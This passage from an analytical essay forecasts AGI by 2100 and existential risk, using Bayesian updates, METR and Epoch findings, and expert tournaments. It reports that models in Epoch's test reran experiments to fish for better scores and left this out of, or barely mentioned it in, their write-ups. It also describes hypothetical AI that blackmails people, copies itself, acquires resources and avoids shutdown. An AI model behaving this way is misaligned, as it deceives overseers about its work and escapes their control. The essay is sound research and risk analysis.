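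He also doubted that the models covered everything important. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from developing AGI first. He expected ten clever people would think of further possibilities, and he asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on his range. Davidson accepted that the report probably leaves out considerations nobody has thought of, and said readers should treat its results as one perspective among several. He defended the average as the right summary for people who choose the option with the best expected outcome, but agreed that other decision rules need the separate models.

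The average is a legitimate estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100, since someone who accepts the weights has no better single probability to give. But Halpern is right that it hides a great deal. The models behind the 20% give probabilities from zero to 35%, and a forecaster who learned that AGI was certainly possible, or that computing power mattered much more than research, would have to change that estimate substantially.

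## Updating the estimate on how AI has progressed

Davidson's 20% prior does not take into account what AI systems can already do. By 2026 they could prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a forecaster needs a way to update the prior on this evidence.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The calculation is easiest with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3. In this form, Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

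odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives by 2100, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI doesn't.

At the start of 2027, Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a prior of about 16.5% for AGI by 2100. The odds are 0.165/0.835, or 0.198. If the evidence is ten times as likely with AGI by 2100 as without it, the odds rise to 1.98. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 1.98/2.98, or 66%. If the evidence is fifty times as likely, the odds rise to 9.9 and the probability to 91%.

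The table repeats the calculation for priors from both ends of Davidson's preferred range. Its first row is for evidence that counts against AGI.

| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 6.5% (first-trial probability 1/1000) | Prior of 16.5% | Prior of 30.5% (first-trial probability 1/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3% | 9% | 18% |
| 3 | 17% | 37% | 57% |
| 10 | 41% | 66% | 81% |
| 50 | 78% | 91% | 96% |

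When the evidence is weak, the choice of reference class still matters a great deal. With a likelihood ratio of 3, the estimates range from 17% to 57%. With a ratio of 50, even the most cautious of these forecasters would give a probability above 75%, and any remaining disagreement is mostly about the ratio.

### Why the ratio is hard to judge

A forecaster has to imagine what AI would look like in 2026 in a century that produces AGI and in one that doesn't, because there is no set of such centuries to compare. Doctors, by contrast, can look up how often a test comes back positive in people with and without the disease.

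Rapid progress is mainly a sign that AGI is near. It is a weaker sign that AGI will arrive by 2100, because a world in which AGI arrives in 2090 might look the same in 2026 as one in which it arrives in 2110. Suppose the evidence is 30 times likelier if AGI arrives before 2040 than if it arrives later or never. Of the 16.5% prior, only about 3.4 percentage points fall before 2040, and the other 13.1 fall between then and 2100. The likelihood ratio for AGI by 2100 is the weighted average:

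(3.4 × 30 + 13.1 × 1)/16.5 = 7

This raises the probability of AGI by 2100 to 58%, whereas a ratio of 30 would have raised it to 86%.

In some worlds without AGI, it is too hard to build, and fast progress in 2026 would be surprising. In others, researchers come close, but then governments ban the work or a war destroys the chip factories. Fast progress would not be surprising in those worlds, so it isn't evidence against them. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to AGI being too hard and 3.5% to people or events stopping it when it is close. Even very strong evidence of progress can at most eliminate the 80%, which leaves 16.5/(16.5 + 3.5), or about 83%, for AGI by 2100. A forecaster whose estimate is much higher must think such a halt is very unlikely.

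Pieces of evidence also overlap. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, which raises an estimate of 16.5% to 84%. But if all three have the same cause, such as a better way to train models on problems with checkable answers, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone, which would raise the estimate to 37%.

A total can grow faster even when the growth rates of its parts stay the same. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. This was not a sign that AI had suddenly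 begun improving faster.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence about the rest of the century is the speed of progress. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. It originally found that this length doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for more recent models is about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR had suspected a speed-up earlier, but from only six data points. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

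In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

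The main public measurement behind this is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

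The estimate is fragile. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's models also scored near the top of many of the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of it.

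Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if the doubling is real. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more training computation and from better algorithms. If each had been contributing half, and computation keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms had been contributing two thirds, the figure is 2.5. To allow for error in METR's estimate, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
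2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises only with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough answer is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Cotra says a much higher or lower number is plausible.

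A forecaster can also enter a tenfold increase in labour directly into the version of Davidson's formula that counts research instead of years. If the increase applied to the whole field, one year would raise total research by the same percentage as about 18 years at the normal growth rate of 4.3%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in that year would be 3.6%, compared with 0.5% if research grew at Davidson's 11%. A forecaster who makes this adjustment has already counted the acceleration and should leave it out of the likelihood ratio.

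People reacted to METR's findings very differently. Cotra called them the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, hardly changed his mind, because he had already expected something similar. He reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both reactions can be right, because evidence should move people only as far as it differs from what they expected. There is therefore no single likelihood ratio for METR's assessment that every reader should adopt.

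Mowshowitz also describes a less dramatic interpretation, in which progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The scores of publicly released models alone are compatible with this, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule it out. A permanently faster rate would bring AGI closer than a single jump would, because its effect would grow every year, but one year of data from one company is very little to extrapolate from.

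### Evidence of slower progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

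Seven weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design and train their successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Even if AI is doing a lot of the work, progress may not have sped up, because the remaining problems could be getting harder at the same time. The October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the later remark is a general impression from an executive with products to sell.

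Epoch AI tested whether AI models can do a whole research project alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Human researchers had recently published a good one, SDPO, which neither model had seen. Each model had to come up with ideas, program them, run the tests and interpret the results, with 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

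Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but made training much slower. The figure drops to 15% if we count only legitimate gains and compare runs of equal length, and Sol seems to have got even that from existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

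Owen and Bye then tried newer models whose training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. So having the idea was not the only difficulty. However, the test covers only one invention, and they stress that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

A test on ordinary office work had a similar result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, from which Anthropic derived the index METR used. A model can therefore score high on such an index and still fall well short of Davidson's AGI.

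These results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's researchers direct the AI and check its work, while the models in Epoch's test had nobody to correct their mistaken conclusions. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. In 2026, AI was very useful to the people who build AI, but it was not a good substitute for them.

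The size of the update depends on how many times more likely AI's progress so far would be if AGI arrives by 2100 than if it does not. A ratio below 3 seems too low, because machines are speeding up the research that might produce AGI, which would be surprising if AGI were centuries away. A ratio of 50 would mean that progress like this almost never stalls for 74 years, and there is no past experience to support that. A ratio between 5 and 20 seems defensible. Starting from 16.5%, that gives a probability of AGI by 2100 between 50% and 80%.

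### Forecasts from 2021 to 2023

Other forecasters had given estimates well above Davidson's prior before any of this happened. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The evidence he summarised included estimates for 2100 of about 70% from a survey of AI researchers, about 80% from Cotra's study of computation and brains, and 20% from Davidson.

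Davidson's 20% is a prior, and averaging it with the other two estimates is the wrong way to use it, because the surveyed researchers and Cotra had already taken the state of AI into account. A plain average of the three is 57%. If they had been his only sources, Karnofsky would have needed to give Davidson's figure a weight of about 15% to reach two thirds. Updating from 20% to two thirds by Bayes' theorem takes a likelihood ratio of 8.

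In September 2022, Nick Beckstead of the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published a 20% probability of AGI by the start of 2043 and 60% by the start of 2100. He used "AGI" to mean AI that would transform the world as much as programs able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. He started from a prior curve like Davidson's, whose version he thought was the best available, and then considered likely progress in hardware and algorithms. Deep learning, the method behind modern AI, had impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, though he did not expect it that soon.

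If Beckstead started from Davidson's 20%, his 60% implies that he multiplied the odds by 6. He offered $500,000 for an analysis that would persuade the FTX Future Fund to lower the figure to 30%, and no prize for raising it. FTX went bankrupt before the competition closed, and Beckstead thought it very unlikely that anybody would receive the money.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders came to the opposite conclusion in 2023. They estimated the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%, by listing the things that would have to happen and multiplying their probabilities. They put the chance that researchers would find the algorithms at 60%, that they would find a fast enough way to train them at 40%, and that running costs would fall to $25 for an hour of human-level work at 16%. Those three multiply to 3.8%, and the remaining steps reduce it to 0.4%. Their definition of AGI also required it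 to learn physical work, which makes it harder to meet than Davidson's. Even so, 0.4% is low compared with the 5.2% that Davidson's formula gave for the same twenty years, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 and before considering any evidence about AI.

One objection is that success in one area can make up for failure in another. If algorithms turn out to be much more efficient than brains, for example, computers need not become so cheap. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for this by estimating each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. That makes the multiplication valid, but the result is still extremely sensitive to the individual estimates. Ten steps at 58% each give 0.4%, while ten steps at 80% each give 11%, and few people can reliably tell a 58% chance from an 80% chance of something that has never happened.

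It is especially hard to imagine how much easier the later steps become once AI can help with them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that AI could speed everything up enormously if it could do AI research more cheaply than people. METR's assessment is evidence that this had begun at one company within three years of their forecast.

### Surveys, panels and platforms

Most current forecasts put AGI well before 2100, but they differ by decades, partly because they are about different events. The table lists the main forecasts.

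| Forecast | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2116 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, spring 2026 | An affordable system outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100 |
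| Prediction markets, early 2026 | AGI on various definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% by 2030 |

According to Sarma and colleagues, the 2023 survey was still the latest large survey of AI researchers as of early 2026. Its respondents therefore had not seen the evidence from 2025 and 2026. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed their median by 69 years. Even when the definition stays the same, the framing of the question can change the answer by 10 to 15 years. The median for occupations was also 48 years earlier than the 2164 given in the previous survey, about a year before. No discovery in that year justified such a change, and the most likely explanation is that most respondents had only vague views about the date.

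Forecasts on the platform Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence went from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. Sarma and colleagues think that similar shifts in surveys, markets and models of computing power strengthen this evidence, but these shifts add only a little, because researchers, traders and modellers all saw the same chatbots and read each other's forecasts.

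Kokotajlo's definition is closest to Davidson's. His median is only a few years away, but he gives about a 10% chance that such a system won't exist until after 2050. A median in the 2030s also doesn't show how much of the remaining probability falls after 2100, so these forecasts are hard to compare directly with Davidson's.

The expert panel put the probability for this century at 80%. Reaching that from a prior of 16.5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 20, the top of the range that seemed defensible above. The panel's actual ratio is probably lower, because its definition of AGI is easier to meet and so deserves a higher prior.

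### Bad classes or an overtaken prior

The gap between 16.5% and 80% might mean that Davidson chose his reference classes badly. If AGI is less like fusion power and more like the atomic bomb, better classes would have given a higher prior. Alternatively, the prior may have been reasonable for someone who knew nothing about modern AI, and the evidence since then supports a higher estimate.

The formula provides a test of the first explanation. With calendar years as trials, even Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, which is far higher than any of the classes suggests, gives only a 51% chance of AGI by 2100, counting from the start of 2027. So no choice of class can produce the panel's 80% in this version of the model. A forecaster could reach 80% by counting each future year as several past ones, but the justification would have to come from evidence about AI.

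If AI passed the Turing test by the end of 2025, that would hardly refute the method, though some critics say the method has already failed because it did not predict that AI would pass. In the test, a machine has to pass for a person in written conversation. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and a start in 1956, the formula gives a 19% chance of success by the end of 2025, and events with a 19% chance happen often.

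The success on the Turing test is still a reason to revise the inputs. It had a 41% chance with a first-trial probability of 1/100, and a 6% chance with 1/1000. Suppose a forecaster gives the three values equal weight in 1956 and thinks the Turing test and AGI belong to the same class. The combined estimate of AGI by 2100, from the start of 2027, is 16% if the forecaster ignores the Turing test and 23% if they count the success. Davidson's classes may well have been somewhat too pessimistic, but correcting them closes only a small part of the gap.

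Most of the gap comes from evidence that Davidson chose not to use. That doesn't prove his prior was good, and whether AGI arrives won't settle that either, since it is only one case. It is more clearly a mistake to keep quoting 20% as a forecast, or to average it with forecasts by people who have looked at how AI has progressed.

### If present methods are not enough

Some people accept all the evidence of progress and still think that AGI needs an idea nobody has had. For them the prior keeps much more of its weight. Let q be the probability that present methods, with steady improvements, lead to AGI by 2100. If they don't, the forecaster is back to asking how long a hard research problem takes, and the reference classes are again the best guide:

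probability of AGI by 2100 = q + (1 − q) × prior

With a prior of 16.5%, a sceptic who sets q at 20% gets an estimate of 33%. Setting q at 50% gives 58%, and setting it at 80% gives 83%. Reaching the panel's 80% requires a q of about 76%.

The 16.5% prior in this formula could be lower or higher. If researchers take until 2040 to find out that present methods fall short, only 60 years remain. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success in those years is 13.5%, and it would be lower still if investors left the field. But AI that falls short of AGI could help people look for the missing idea. In the earlier calculation with mathematical conjectures, counting each year of research as two raised the estimate from 24% to 38%. For the sceptic at 20%, replacing 16.5% with 13.5% or 38% gives a final probability of 31% or 50%.

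Epoch's test partly supports this sceptic, because the models could neither find a new training method nor fully reproduce one they had seen. But the test covered only one problem in one year, while the 20% estimate for q applies to 74 years of improvements. Someone who sets q near zero, and so stays at the prior, has to explain why methods that progressed so quickly up to 2026 would stop short of AGI even after decades more work.

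## From the timing of AGI to existential risk

Many people care when AGI will arrive because they fear it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The simplest way to get from one probability to the other is to multiply:

probability of a catastrophe from AGI = probability of AGI by 2100 × probability of a catastrophe if AGI arrives

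Beckstead gave figures for both factors when he set out his views for the Future Fund in 2022: a 60% probability of AGI by 2100, and a 15% probability that, if AGI were developed by 2070, losing control of it would end humanity or drastically curtail its potential. The product is 9%, or 3% with Davidson's 20% prior in place of the 60%.

Beckstead described his numbers as "fair betting odds", at which he would have been about equally willing to take either side. His prize competition also offered a reward for moving the 15% conditional risk down to 7% or up to 35%. With a 60% chance of AGI, those figures would mean a total risk of 4% or 21%. In May 2023 a group of superforecasters answered almost the same questions. Their median for AGI by 2100 was also 60%, but their median for the conditional risk was 6%, which makes the product 3.6%.

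The 9% includes catastrophes that happen after 2100, such as one caused by an AGI built in 2095. It covers only loss of control, because the 15% excludes a second danger the Future Fund listed, that a few people would use AGI to seize enormous power.

The 15% also assumes AGI by 2070, so it doesn't strictly apply to the whole 60%. Beckstead thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a given year at the start of the period as in one at the end of the century. If the probability falls steadily in between, about 41 of the 60 percentage points come before 2070 and 19 after. The earlier years then contribute 6.2 points of risk. Beckstead did not give a conditional risk for AGI that arrives after 2070. The later years contribute 2.8 points if that risk stays at 15%, about 1 if it drops to 5%, and 5.6 if it doubles, so the total could be anywhere from 7% to 12%.

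### When the risk depends on the date

If the conditional risk changes over time, a forecaster has to multiply the probability that AGI arrives in each period by the risk for that period, then add the results. In a hypothetical example, AGI might have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives early and a 10% chance if it arrives late.

| Case | AGI early | AGI late | AGI by 2100 | Risk of catastrophe |
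|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 40% | 60% | 9% |
| Early arrival becomes likelier, late arrival stays the same | 50% | 40% | 90% | 16.5% |
| Early arrival becomes likelier at the expense of late arrival | 50% | 10% | 60% | 13.5% |

In the first row, the average conditional risk is 15%, so the simple product gives the right answer. In the second row, it would give 13.5%, which is too low because most of the added probability falls in the more dangerous period. In the third row, the probability of AGI by 2100 is the same as in the first, but the risk is 50% higher.

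Evidence that AGI is near can therefore raise the risk of a catastrophe by a larger factor than it raises the probability of AGI. In the earlier example, such evidence raised the probability of AGI by 2100 from 16.5% to 58%, and the probability of AGI before 2040 from 3.4% to 51%. If AGI before 2040 counts as early, the invented risks of 25% for early AGI and 10% for late AGI imply that the chance of a catastrophe rises from 2.2% to 13.5%. That is about a sixfold increase, while the probability of AGI by 2100 rises by a factor of about three and a half.

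### Is earlier AGI more dangerous?

The main reason to think earlier AGI would be more dangerous is that precautions take time. Researchers need years to learn how to make advanced AI do what its developers intend, and governments need years to write and enforce rules. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts in spring 2023 from 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The median concerned participant gave a 25% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That would fall to 2% if, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the control problem agreed on a theoretical solution, but the same participant gave this only a 5% chance. If a solution is possible but takes decades to find, AGI built in the 2030s would arrive before it.

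The median sceptic's estimate of existential risk would also fall, from 0.10% to 0.05%, if corporate investment in AI dropped to a quarter of its 2021 level. This is poor evidence that early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI, because less investment also makes it less likely that anyone will build dangerous AI by 2100, and the sceptics may have lowered their estimate for that reason alone.

Late arrival could also be more dangerous. Many sceptics thought extinction unlikely because killing every human is so difficult, and they said they would worry more if technology capable of it were on the way. Weapons and robots will probably be more advanced in 2080 than in 2035, so a hostile AGI would have more powerful tools. Computing power will probably be cheaper too, so if the last missing idea came in 2080, many groups might be able to build AGI at once, whereas in 2035 governments might have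 only a few very large companies to watch. A long wait also leaves more time for a major war. The median concerned participant thought a war between major powers by 2030 would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe from 25% to 40%.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants how they would revise their estimates of the risk if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimate, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some of the eight reasoned that such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI. The growth would then be evidence that the risk is lower, but this doesn't mean that developing AI faster would make it safer.

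The argument from lack of time seems strongest for AGI within the next decade or so, when laws and safety methods would have to develop very quickly. It is much less clear that AGI in 2060 would be more dangerous than AGI in 2090. Nobody has data to estimate figures like the 25% and 10% in the example, so a forecaster who uses the version that depends on the date should try several pairs.

### Reference classes for catastrophe

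Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the conditional risk from reference classes, as Davidson did for the arrival of AGI. He assumed that superhuman AGI exists and looked for classes it might belong to. For some classes, he estimated how often a member causes extinction or something comparable. For others, he estimated what share of the available resources their members control, or how often they transform society. The table gives his results for the first fifty years.

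| Reference class | What he counted | Extinction, arithmetic mean | Extinction, geometric mean | Control of resources, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Extinctions and land use after humans and other capable animals appeared | 6.7% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Earlier inventions | Threatening inventions that ended humanity; major ones that transformed society | 3.9% | 2.8% | 14% |
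| Product defects | Cars, medicines and meat with serious faults | 2.3% | 0.06% | none |
| Current AI systems | Serious incidents; work that AI could automate | 0.07% | 0.14% | 31% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons | 0.005% | 0.0004% | none |
| Governments and companies | Shares of spending, jobs and assets | none | none | 20% |

He gave the most weight to the species class, then to the known extinction threats, and much less to the others. He then pooled the estimates using both a weighted arithmetic mean, which is an average where some entries count for more, and a weighted geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root. With equal weights on 10% and 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.33%, so one high estimate affects the geometric mean much less. A single estimate of zero would make the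 geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next lowest estimate.

Freitas-Groff's results for human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with pooled means of about 0.03% and 4%. For AI control of the resources humans now have, they range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. Some of the means can't be right, because they fall outside the range of the estimates they combine. In the class of current AI systems, the arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy is below the lowest estimate, and the geometric mean for extinction is above the highest. Weights that add up to less than one would cause both errors. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and doesn't present the results as final.

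The estimate from the species class depends heavily on which species are included. About half of all species of very large land animals died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the only suitable case, the rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff found no sign that the other great apes had caused extinctions, so averaging over the eight species of great ape gives 6%, and averaging over some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. He cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. This suggests that a lead in intelligence is not always enough to give one species control over another. It could also mean that the lead has to be very large, as many people imagine superhuman AGI's lead over humans would be.

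For inventions, Freitas-Groff used a formula equivalent to Davidson's, with a first-trial probability of 1/2 and half a virtual success. If k threatening inventions have come and gone without ending humanity, the probability that the next one will is

0.5/(k + 1)

That is about 6% for seven inventions and 0.6% for 81, close to the two ends of his range. The estimate depends on how finely he divides the list and on the generous starting point, because the record contains no extinctions. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, since nobody would be left to write it after an extinction. Even if we ignore this bias, the record rules out little. If each invention had a 48% chance of ending humanity, there would still be a 1% chance of surviving all seven.

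Control of resources is harder to interpret as a risk. Freitas-Groff uses the term to mean the share of the future's value that AI would determine, so a 20% share isn't a 20% probability that something happens. AI's influence could be good or bad, and people might still decide what the AI does. He suggests that the probability of existential catastrophe lies between his figures for extinction and for control. It can't be lower than the probability of extinction, but it could be higher than the figure for control.

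His estimates without a time limit are the best ones to multiply by the probability of AGI, because a catastrophe might come long after AGI does. Their pooled mean is 5% or 0.13%, depending on the method of averaging. Multiplied by Davidson's 20%, these give a 1% or a 0.026% chance of extinction, which differ by a factor of 38. Going from one end of Davidson's preferred range of first-trial probabilities to the other changes the probability of AGI by 2100 by less than a factor of five. The arithmetic mean is the better choice for somebody who is unsure which class is right, because Davidson mixes his models the same way. But it makes the result depend heavily on the class with the highest rate, which here is the one about mammoths and giant sloths.

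### The forecasting tournament

Surveys of professional forecasters and people who study AI give a similarly wide range. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another over four months. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3%. For a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

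The discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to explain if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm their beliefs, especially on questions that would be resolved too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were.

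Timing explains some of the superforecasters' low risk estimate. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, on a definition close to Beckstead's. They also said that AGI by 2070 would more than quadruple their estimate of extinction risk, which implies a conditional risk of at least 1.5%. Beckstead's figures were roughly 41% for AGI by 2070 and 15% for the conditional risk. His probability of AGI was therefore about three times theirs, and his conditional risk was up to ten times theirs. Part of the difference in conditional risk arises because his 15% includes catastrophes that leave survivors.

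By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks at four results on AI, including AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given these results a 9.7% probability, and domain experts 24.6%. This is a reason to think the superforecasters' dates for AGI were too late.

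The experts could still be wrong about the danger. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. A forecaster can learn from test scores that AI is improving faster than expected without learning whether people will keep control of it.

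### Sceptics and concerned experts

After the tournament, Rosenberg and colleagues investigated why people disagreed. They chose 22 participants for their opposing views. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others. For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and held video calls with members of the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

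| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Such AI exists but people don't deploy it widely, by 2100 | 20% | 4% |
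| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive don't explain this disagreement, at least if AGI means AI that surpasses people at nearly all economically important thinking. Both groups were almost equally confident that such AI would exist by 2100. Dividing each group's final median estimate of catastrophe by its median estimate for such AI gives a conditional risk of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the individual ratios, but adjusting for this wouldn't close a gap of more than a hundredfold.

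Part of the disagreement about risk comes from how long each group expected AI to take to go from thinking better than people to running the world. The sceptics expected this to take centuries. They thought a few important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and companies and governments would adopt AI slowly or decide against it. The concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development once it reached human level, and thought it could act in the physical world by persuading, paying or blackmailing people. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates of the probability of severe harm nearly converged, but the concerned group placed most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

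The two groups also started, in effect, from different reference classes. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants began with what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, which is Freitas-Groff's species class. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often species had died out. Three others lowered theirs because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

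Waiting for more evidence is unlikely to resolve much of the disagreement. The most useful question the participants found for narrowing it was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if the answer was no.

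This study can't show how common either view is, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who already held one or the other. Their definition of existential catastrophe was also narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. It would exclude a future in which billions of people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule, although many people would call that a catastrophe.

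### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They do not object to forecasting as research or as an aid to private decisions. But they argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the release of powerful open models, owes them a justification that goes beyond somebody's guess.

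They consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate. The first is to point to past cases, but they reject the reference classes others have tried, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine the frequency of small asteroid impacts with the physics of large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to ask for trust based on a good record.

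Narayanan and Kapoor reject the third justification with a thought experiment about two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it accurately, while the second never gives a figure below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. Showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, and about a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster who greatly exaggerates tiny risks can therefore have an excellent record. The logarithmic score even encourages exaggeration, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite.

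This objection is strong against relying on the difference between 1% and one in a million, but weaker against estimates of 20%. If a forecaster repeatedly gave 20% to things that almost never happen, twenty forecasts would usually be enough to reveal the error, because if each event really had a 20% chance, there would be only about a 1% chance that none of them happened. But those twenty events would have to resemble an AI catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anything does. Their case therefore rests mainly on the absence of a reference class.

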